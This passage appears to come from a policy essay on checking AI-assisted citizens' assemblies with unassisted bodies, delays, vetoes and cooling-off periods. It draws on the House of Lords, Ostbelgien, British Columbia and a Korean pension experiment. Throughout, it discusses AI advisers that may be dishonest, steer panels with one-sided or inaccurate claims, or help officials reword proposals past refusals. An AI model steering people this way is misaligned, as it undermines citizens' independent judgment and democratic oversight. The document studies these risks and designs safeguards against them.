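A power of delay lets the elected body win in the end but makes it wait. The best-known example is the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament. If the Lords reject a bill that the elected House of Commons has passed, the Commons can pass it again in the next session, and it becomes law without the Lords' consent. The Lords can delay most bills by about a year, and bills that deal only with tax or spending by a month.

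Parliament replaced the Lords' general veto with a power of delay in 1911. By the end of 2004, only seven acts had become law over the Lords' objections, the last of them a ban on hunting with dogs. A government facing a year's wait often prefers to compromise or drop a bill, so the small number doesn't show that the Lords were weak. The power matters most shortly before an election, when a government may not have a year left.

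A city panel that meets for two weekends would have trouble using a power like this, because it will have disbanded before the delay ends. The Lords are still sitting when the bill comes back and can judge whether the government has dealt with their objections. The city would need a standing assembly, or a fresh panel at the end of the delay. It would also need to specify what the council must do in the meantime, such as commission independent evidence on how often relatives put pressure on patients.

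### Tiebreak

A tiebreaker acts only when two other bodies disagree. In the assisted-dying case, the chatbot panel might support the law while the council's own officials oppose it, and the unassisted panel would then choose between them. This takes less work than reviewing every proposal, and the unassisted panel could not override a recommendation that everyone else supports.

But everyone else may agree because they all consulted the same adviser. Suppose a chatbot recommends ten harmful proposals and persuades both the assisted panel and the officials to support eight of them. The tiebreaker will see only the other two. A tiebreak is therefore weakest against shared influence, which is a reason to want an unassisted body. The tiebreak would work better if the council reached its view without AI, or if the unassisted panel could also review a random sample of the agreed proposals.

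### What a veto costs

Suppose AI advisers back 100 proposals, of which 10 are harmful and 90 are good, and the council would adopt them all. An unassisted body with a veto blocks 6 of the harmful proposals (60%) and 18 of the good ones (20%). The veto is worthwhile only if adopting a harmful proposal does more than three times as much damage as blocking a good one.

In general, the break-even ratio is:

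(good proposals × share of them blocked) ÷ (harmful proposals × share of them blocked)

| Harmful proposals out of 100 | Share of harmful ones blocked | Share of good ones blocked | Harmful adoptions prevented | Good proposals lost | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 20% | 6 | 18 | 3 |
| 10 | 30% | 25% | 3 | 22.5 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 25% | 25% | 2.5 | 22.5 | 9 |
| 2 | 60% | 20% | 1.2 | 19.6 | 16.3 |
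| 30 | 30% | 25% | 9 | 17.5 | 1.9 |

The body in the first row is three times as likely to block a harmful proposal as a good one. But 18 of its 24 vetoes are mistakes, because good proposals far outnumber harmful ones. A council could truthfully complain that most of the body's vetoes are wrong, and the public might abolish the veto even if it was preventing disasters.

The size of the panel matters as well. If 55% of the public would support a law after deliberating, a random panel of 50 will fail to give it a majority more than a quarter of the time, even if members vote independently. If a veto required 30 votes against, the panel would wrongly block such a law only about 2% of the time, but it would then let through most laws that 55% of the public would oppose. In the assisted-dying case, the unassisted panel's 28 votes against would not be enough for a veto.

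Delay performs much better than a veto on the same assumptions. Suppose each good law would bring equal benefits every year for 20 years, so a one-year delay loses 5% of its value. Delaying 18 good laws then loses as much value as blocking 0.9 of one. If the extra year leads the council to drop half of the 6 harmful proposals, delay is worthwhile as long as adopting a harmful proposal does more than 0.3 times as much harm as losing a good law. If the council dropped only one in twenty of the harmful proposals, this break-even ratio would be 3, the same as for the veto. These figures assume that every good law survives its delay, which is optimistic if an election intervenes.

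### Irreversible decisions and more capable advisers

A veto is easier to justify when a mistake is hard to reverse. Suppose a harmful law does as much harm each year as a good law does good, and a good law would last 20 years. If the council notices the harm and repeals the harmful law after two years, the mistake does a tenth as much damage as losing a good law, and the veto isn't worth having. If the harm lasts for 200 years, the mistake does ten times as much damage as losing a good law, and a veto is worth having even for the much less discerning body in the table's second row.

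The House of Lords still has a full veto over bills that would extend the life of a parliament beyond five years. This exception is sensible because voters can remove a government that passes a bad tax law, but they may have no chance to remove one that has postponed the election. A city could similarly reserve its unassisted body's veto for decisions that would weaken the city's ability to correct later decisions, such as giving an AI system control of a service after dismissing everyone who knows how to run it.

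Refusing a proposal can have irreversible effects too. The council can repeal an assisted-dying law, but it can't bring back someone who died under pressure from relatives, and it can't undo the suffering of a patient who died while the law was blocked. The case for a veto is much clearer when wrongly approving a proposal does permanent harm and wrongly blocking it doesn't.

As advisers become more capable than the people who check them, the veto becomes harder to justify. The advisers' proposals may depend on evidence the members can't follow, so the members will find it harder to tell harmful proposals from good ones. If they go from blocking 60% of the harmful proposals and 20% of the good ones to blocking 30% and 25%, the break-even ratio rises from 3 to 7.5. If they block both kinds equally often, it rises to 9, the same as for a body that vetoes at random. An adviser that is honest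 as well as capable will also back fewer harmful proposals, which raises the ratio further. If 2 in 100 proposals are harmful, the ratio is about 16 even for a body that still blocks 60% of the harmful proposals and 20% of the good ones.

A capable adviser might not be honest, though. If steering made 30 of the 100 proposals harmful, the break-even ratio would be only 1.9 for a body that blocked 30% of harmful proposals and 25% of good ones, because there would be many more harmful proposals to catch. The most important number is therefore how many harmful proposals advisers back, and an ability gap makes that number difficult to estimate. The same gap can lead someone who trusts the advisers to conclude that the veto is useless and someone who distrusts them to conclude that it's even more necessary.

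### Who should have the last word

Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, would give citizens more than a veto. In her book *Politics without Politicians*, as Internazionale describes it, she argues for a political system run entirely by rotating groups of citizens. These citizens could start reforms as well as block them. She has suggested using AI in assemblies for translation, facilitation and fact-checking, so she isn't arguing for keeping it out. But if a group of citizens had the final say, any influence an AI had over them would pass into law with no other body to stop it. Anyone who accepts her view and worries about AI steering citizens has a strong reason to keep some of these groups unassisted.

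Most of the advocates Internazionale interviewed want assemblies to remain advisory. They think assemblies should give people a stronger voice within the existing system, and they see the politicians' final say as a strength. A commenter on the 2016 Irish report card made a democratic argument for this position, writing that voters can hold the government to account through parliament but can't do the same to a convention, and that automatically accepting a convention's recommendations would usurp parliament's role. RNZ reported that speakers and audience members at a 2026 forum in New Zealand's parliament said assemblies undervalue expertise and that members in other countries have received threats. Threats are a particular worry for a body with a veto, because changing a few members' votes can change the law.

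Voters can settle some disagreements, as they have in Ireland. A citizens' assembly there voted by 64% to allow abortion without restriction, and 66% of voters then approved the constitutional change that made reform possible. A referendum addresses the objection about accountability, but many voters would consult chatbots before voting, so the decision wouldn't be free of AI. Referendums are also slow and expensive, so a city could use them only for its largest questions.

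The objection that a veto entrenches the status quo applies even if the body is wise and accountable. An unassisted body with a veto can stop a reform but can't start one, so the veto favors people who benefit from present arrangements, whatever the body's members think. The members also have a reason to be too cautious. Victims of a harmful law can blame them for letting it through, but hardly anyone can identify the people a good law would have helped if the body blocks it.

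British Columbia shows how much an approval threshold can favour the existing system. The Canadian province set up a citizens' assembly in 2004. The assembly worked for almost ten months, held 50 public hearings and received 1,603 written submissions, according to the Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform. It recommended a more proportional voting system. In a 2005 referendum, 57.7% of voters agreed, with majorities in 77 of the 79 districts. But the government had required 60%, so the 42.3% who voted against it kept the old system in place. The proposal would have passed if about 39,000 of the 1.7 million voters had switched sides.

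Support fell to 39.1% in the second referendum, in 2009. A defender of the 60% rule can argue that the high threshold may have prevented a change that voters would soon have regretted. But the second vote came four years later and followed publicly funded campaigns on both sides, so it doesn't show that the 2005 majority was mistaken.

The city could reduce the bias by making each veto lapse after a year unless a fresh panel renews it. If the two panels judge independently, both will block 36% of the harmful proposals and 4% of the good ones, or 3.6 of each. The break-even ratio falls from 3 to 1, not counting any harm from the year's wait. However, requiring renewal lets through 2.4 more harmful proposals, so a single panel's veto is still better if adopting a harmful proposal does more than six times as much damage as losing a good one. This is another reason to reserve permanent vetoes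 for decisions that are hard to reverse. The city could also let the unassisted body force a council vote on reforms that officials have shelved, so that it could advance proposals as well as block them.

### Agendas and endurance

A veto means little if officials choose which proposals it covers. Ostbelgien was unusually well protected against this at first because politicians had no control over the topics, as Bertelsmann Stiftung's *The Ostbelgien Model* explains. Parliament later changed the rules. Velghe, Bottin and colleagues (2025), in *The Ostbelgien Model*, report that at least one topic must now come from the group of party representatives who set parliament's own agenda. They see a benefit if citizens get a say before politicians make up their minds, but they also think that how much control parliament has needs watching. The danger is greater for a body meant to check AI, since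 officials could ask an AI adviser to predict which topics would cause trouble, then leave those topics off the agenda.

People also do this work slowly, while officials with AI could draft a new proposal in an afternoon. Ostbelgien's founders planned one to three assemblies a year, but following up several sets of recommendations at once was too much for the staff and the permanent council. The region now plans five assemblies in each parliamentary term, or about one a year.

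Officials could also get a harmful proposal past the body by repeatedly rewording and resubmitting it. If each panel has a 60% chance of blocking the proposal, and officials may try five fresh panels, the chance that at least one lets it through is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. The chance may be even higher, because an AI could study the reasons for each refusal and write the next version to address them. Sometimes this would fix a real fault in the proposal, so banning all resubmissions would be a mistake. The city could instead require officials to show a substantive change and allow only one new attempt a year.

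An unassisted body is also at a disadvantage when it writes anything itself. Velghe and colleagues report that in Ostbelgien's early years, parliament often found recommendations too vague to turn into law or found that they repeated existing measures. The French government was more responsive to detailed recommendations. A body without AI will therefore need human lawyers and researchers who work for it and not for the council, or officials can dismiss its objections as amateur work.

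The rules must also cover what happens if the body runs out of time. If unanswered proposals pass, officials can get proposals passed by sending more than the body's members can read. If they fail, the body can block any proposal by not answering. A limit on how many proposals officials may send each year would avoid both problems, but officials might respond by putting one harmful measure in a bill with nine good ones.

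## Cooling-off periods and judging before consulting AI

A separate unassisted body needs its own members, researchers and lawyers. A cheaper option is to use the people who consult AI as their own baseline. Organisers can record what people think before they consult AI, or require a cooling-off period without AI before their decision becomes final. Unlike the House of Lords' power of delay, which gives a government time to change a bill, a cooling-off period gives the people who voted time to change their minds.

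### The Korean pension experiment

On 12 August 2026 the Korean Association for Policy Studies tried recording a first vote, with about 250 participants at its conference in Gwangju. The subject was the national pension, which Korea had reformed the year before without ending doubts about its long-term finances. The newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun described the plan for the 100-minute event:

1. Experts explain three further reforms and answer questions.
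2. Participants choose one without AI. They also write down why they chose it, why they rejected the others, and any conditions on their support.
3. An AI system analyses these answers, picks out the main issues, and shows how views differ by age and income.
4. Participants discuss the analysis with the experts and vote again.
5. The AI uses everything collected so far to write a fourth reform, Plan D. Participants accept it, accept it on conditions, or reject it.

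The association's president, Lee Seokhwan, told the newspaper that he mainly wanted to know how people's choices would change after they had help from AI, and whether generations and income groups would move closer together. Seeing whether people would accept the AI's plan was not the main aim.

The Wi-Fi and servers couldn't handle 250 people at once, so the organisers left some stages incomplete, according to Asia Business Daily's *National Pension Reform Plan Co-Developed by AI and Humans*. The article describes Plan D but gives no vote counts. The association promised to publish its findings online and present a paper at its autumn conference.

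Even complete vote counts wouldn't show what the AI had changed. Between the two votes, participants were also due to learn what other people thought, question the experts again and spend more time on the problem. Any of these could change votes, and opinion has shifted substantially in Korean deliberations with no reported help from AI. In a four-day deliberation on climate law in 2026, support for making the largest emission cuts early rose from 51.2% to 77.9%, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *탄소 감축 ‘더 빨리·더 많이’…시민 78% ‘조기 감축’ 선택*.

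Smaller differences between income groups wouldn't be good evidence of an AI effect either. In *연금개혁 방향 선호 요인에 대한 연구*, Han and Oh found that income, sex and employment status had less influence on participants' preferences after a 2024 deliberation on pension reform, while political ideology had more.

The association could have isolated the AI's contribution by dividing the participants at random between two rooms. People in both rooms would vote, learn the reasons others in their room gave, and question the experts, but one room would get the AI's analysis and the other a summary by human staff. If the 125 people in each room voted independently, a gap of up to about 12 percentage points between the rooms in the second vote could easily arise by chance. Adjusting for the first vote would probably reduce this margin of error.

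The verdict on Plan D would also be hard to interpret because the plan closely resembles Plan B, one of the experts' three. Both would raise the pension age to 68 and put 100 trillion won of surplus tax revenue into the fund, but Plan D would add 0.3% of GDP each year instead of 0.25%. People who accept Plan D may do so simply because they like Plan B.

Participants also chose one of the experts' three plans but judged Plan D by itself. If 40% had chosen Plan B and 70% had then accepted Plan D, the 30-point difference could come from people who preferred another plan but would also have accepted Plan B. Asking participants whether they could accept each of the four plans would have allowed a fair comparison.

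### Answering before seeing advice

A first vote can also change how people use AI, because people who have worked out their own answer can compare it with the AI's. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' main experiment lacked this safeguard because they saw GPT-4's answer before they began their research.

Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's is a cognitive forcing function, a design feature that makes people think analytically before they accept a recommendation. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports an early experiment in which such features reduced overreliance on AI more than explaining the AI's recommendations did. The result covers cognitive forcing functions in general, so it is only indirect evidence for asking for an answer first.

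The experiment also found that people tended to perform better with the systems they trusted and liked less. If an organiser let assembly members choose the design they liked most, they might therefore pick one that made them less careful. The benefit was greatest for people with a high need for cognition, who enjoy effortful thinking, so a first vote might mostly help members who would have questioned the chatbot anyway.

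A recorded answer can also become an anchor, which people adjust too little when they learn something new. Suppose the panel member who would support the assisted-dying law if fewer than 1% of patients were acting under pressure from relatives writes down a guess of 3%. The chatbot then correctly tells her that the figure is 0.5%. If she gives the two numbers equal weight, she settles on 1.75% and votes against the law. Without a written guess, she might have accepted the correct figure and voted for the law. But if the chatbot had been wrong and her guess right, giving weight to her guess would have kept her from voting for the law by mistake.

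A smaller change of opinion after a first vote is therefore not necessarily an improvement. Researchers could test whether it is by having half the participants answer first, then giving everyone a mixture of true and false claims. If answering first cut acceptance of false claims from 60% to 40%, but of true claims only from 80% to 75%, it would have helped people tell true claims from false ones. If it cut both by 20 points, it might just have made people more stubborn.

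Organisers can keep first votes secret so that nobody feels obliged to defend theirs in public. A city with many panels could also skip the first vote in a random selection of them. If those panels' final votes differed from the rest by more than chance would produce, recording a first judgment would have influenced the outcome.

### How long AI persuasion lasts

Much of AI's influence fades by itself, but some persists, so a waiting period is only a partial remedy. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), language models tried to persuade British adults of particular political opinions. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained.

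Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report a longer follow-up in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a revised version of the June preprint that compared AI with debate champions and canvassers. In September 2026, they asked 2,782 participants for their opinions again, 5 to 10 months after the conversations.

| Persuader | Effect straight after the conversation | Effect 5 to 10 months later | 95% confidence interval for the later effect |
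|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 |

The AI's lead over the human persuaders shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5 but was still detectable. In the separate donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

The AI's influence doesn't seem to fade at a steady rate. If 40% of it survived each month, only about 0.01% would remain after ten months, whereas about 14% remained at the later follow-up. This comparison is rough because the two papers tested different models, but it suggests that most of the influence fades fairly early and a small part lasts longer than any waiting period a city is likely to impose.

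These AIs had instructions to persuade. An ordinary AI adviser may push less hard but talk to the same person far more often, and researchers know less about that kind of influence. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most studies used simplified, one-off situations, such as rating a single message.

The effects of repeated conversations could accumulate. If a chatbot moved someone's views by 10 points every month, and 40% of the total shift remained at the next conversation, the shift would be 10 points after the first conversation, 14 after the second and 15.6 after the third. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of more than 30,000 conversational turns, should help researchers test this. Each participant discussed one topic, such as climate change, with the same AI model over four weeks.

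### What persistence says about the quality of advice

Sound learning should last, so a lasting effect isn't necessarily bad. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which chatbots persuaded people to reject conspiracy beliefs, and the researchers followed up two months later. If good evidence changed someone's mind, she should still reject the conspiracy theory at the follow-up.

Fading doesn't show that the influence was bad either, since people also forget true facts. A chatbot might raise support for the assisted-dying law by 10 points, 6 by explaining the law correctly and 4 by telling one-sided stories. If 40% of each effect remains after a month, the panel keeps 2.4 points from the explanation and 1.6 from the stories, so the wait has reduced the learning and the steering by the same proportion.

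Waiting would help more if the effects of false or misleading claims faded faster than those of good ones. Organisers can't count on people to reject the bad claims by themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and how strongly people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally associated with persuasion.

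Slowing the AI during the conversation may be more useful than waiting afterwards. The AI normally replied in less than a second with almost 300 words, while elite debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Its persuasive effect fell by about four points, to the level of debaters who had practised against the AI.

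An adviser as persuasive as an elite debater can still steer a panel, and shorter answers leave out true claims along with false ones. The researchers also limited length and speed together, so the experiment can't show how much the extra time to think contributed.

### Impulse and considered belief

Many waiting periods outside politics are meant to keep people from acting on impulse. Some US states make people wait several days to buy a gun. *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults* describes this wait as a way to prevent impulsive suicides and assaults committed in anger.

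The evidence that these delays save lives is mixed. *Achieving health equity in US suicides* quotes an estimate that they reduce gun suicides by 7–11%. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* estimates a 2% reduction in gun suicides, with a 95% interval from a 9% fall to a 6% rise. It estimates a 1% reduction in gun homicides, with a wider interval. A literature review cited in *Imperfect Synthetic Controls* finds "moderate evidence" of fewer gun suicides.

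Even if waiting periods for gun purchases work well, they are weak evidence that delays after AI advice would help. A suicidal crisis may pass within a week, so a delay can save someone's life without changing what she knows. But a panel member steered by a chatbot has thought about the law and has reasons for her view. Those reasons may seem just as good a week later, because nothing has shown her what the chatbot left out.

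Impulse plays some part in deliberation. Members might go along with the group at the end of an emotional session and regret it the next morning. A delay of a few days could help, whether or not they had used AI.

Under European Union consumer law, people who buy something online can usually cancel within 14 days without giving a reason. The purchase stands unless the buyer cancels, so a low cancellation rate could mean that buyers are satisfied or that they never reconsidered. A city would face the same uncertainty if it let a panel's vote stand unless members asked to reopen it. Requiring a second vote would at least make every member answer again.

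### Making the wait useful

A waiting period is more likely to expose steering if members spend it away from the chatbot and learn something that could change their minds. If they keep asking it about assisted dying, each conversation may renew the effect that was fading. Organisers can ask members to stop, but they can't enforce this at home any better than they can with an unassisted panel. Switching to another company's chatbot may not help much if it has the same bias.

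New information can remind members of what they have forgotten as well as correct the chatbot's errors. In the example with the 10-point rise, giving members a summary of the law just before the final vote could bring the effect of the correct explanation back to 6 points, while the effect of the stories stayed at 1.6. Human experts would need to write or check the summary.

Members also need to hear objections from people who disagree with them. A member may know the disability campaigners' case only from the chatbot's summary, which could be accurate but weak. Meeting a campaigner lets her ask the questions the summary didn't answer.

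To learn which part of the process matters, organisers could randomly divide chatbot users into two groups after the first AI-assisted vote. One group would only wait, while the other would also hear objections. If support fell from 62% to 58% in the first group and to 50% in the second, the objections would account for 8 of the 12 points lost in the second group. An organiser who tested only the combination might credit the delay with all 12. But with 25 people in each group, chance could easily produce differences of this size, so the city would need to pool results from many panels.

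A drop in support after members hear objections wouldn't prove that the chatbot had steered anyone, because good objections can also change views that people formed fairly. To learn what the members would have thought without AI, organisers would still need an unassisted group that waited as long and heard the same objections.

The best length for the wait is uncertain. The AI studies followed up after a month or more, so we can't tell from them how much influence would fade in a week. If their results are a fair guide, extending the wait from one month to ten would remove roughly another quarter of the original effect, but patients who wanted the assisted-dying law would wait nine more months for a decision.
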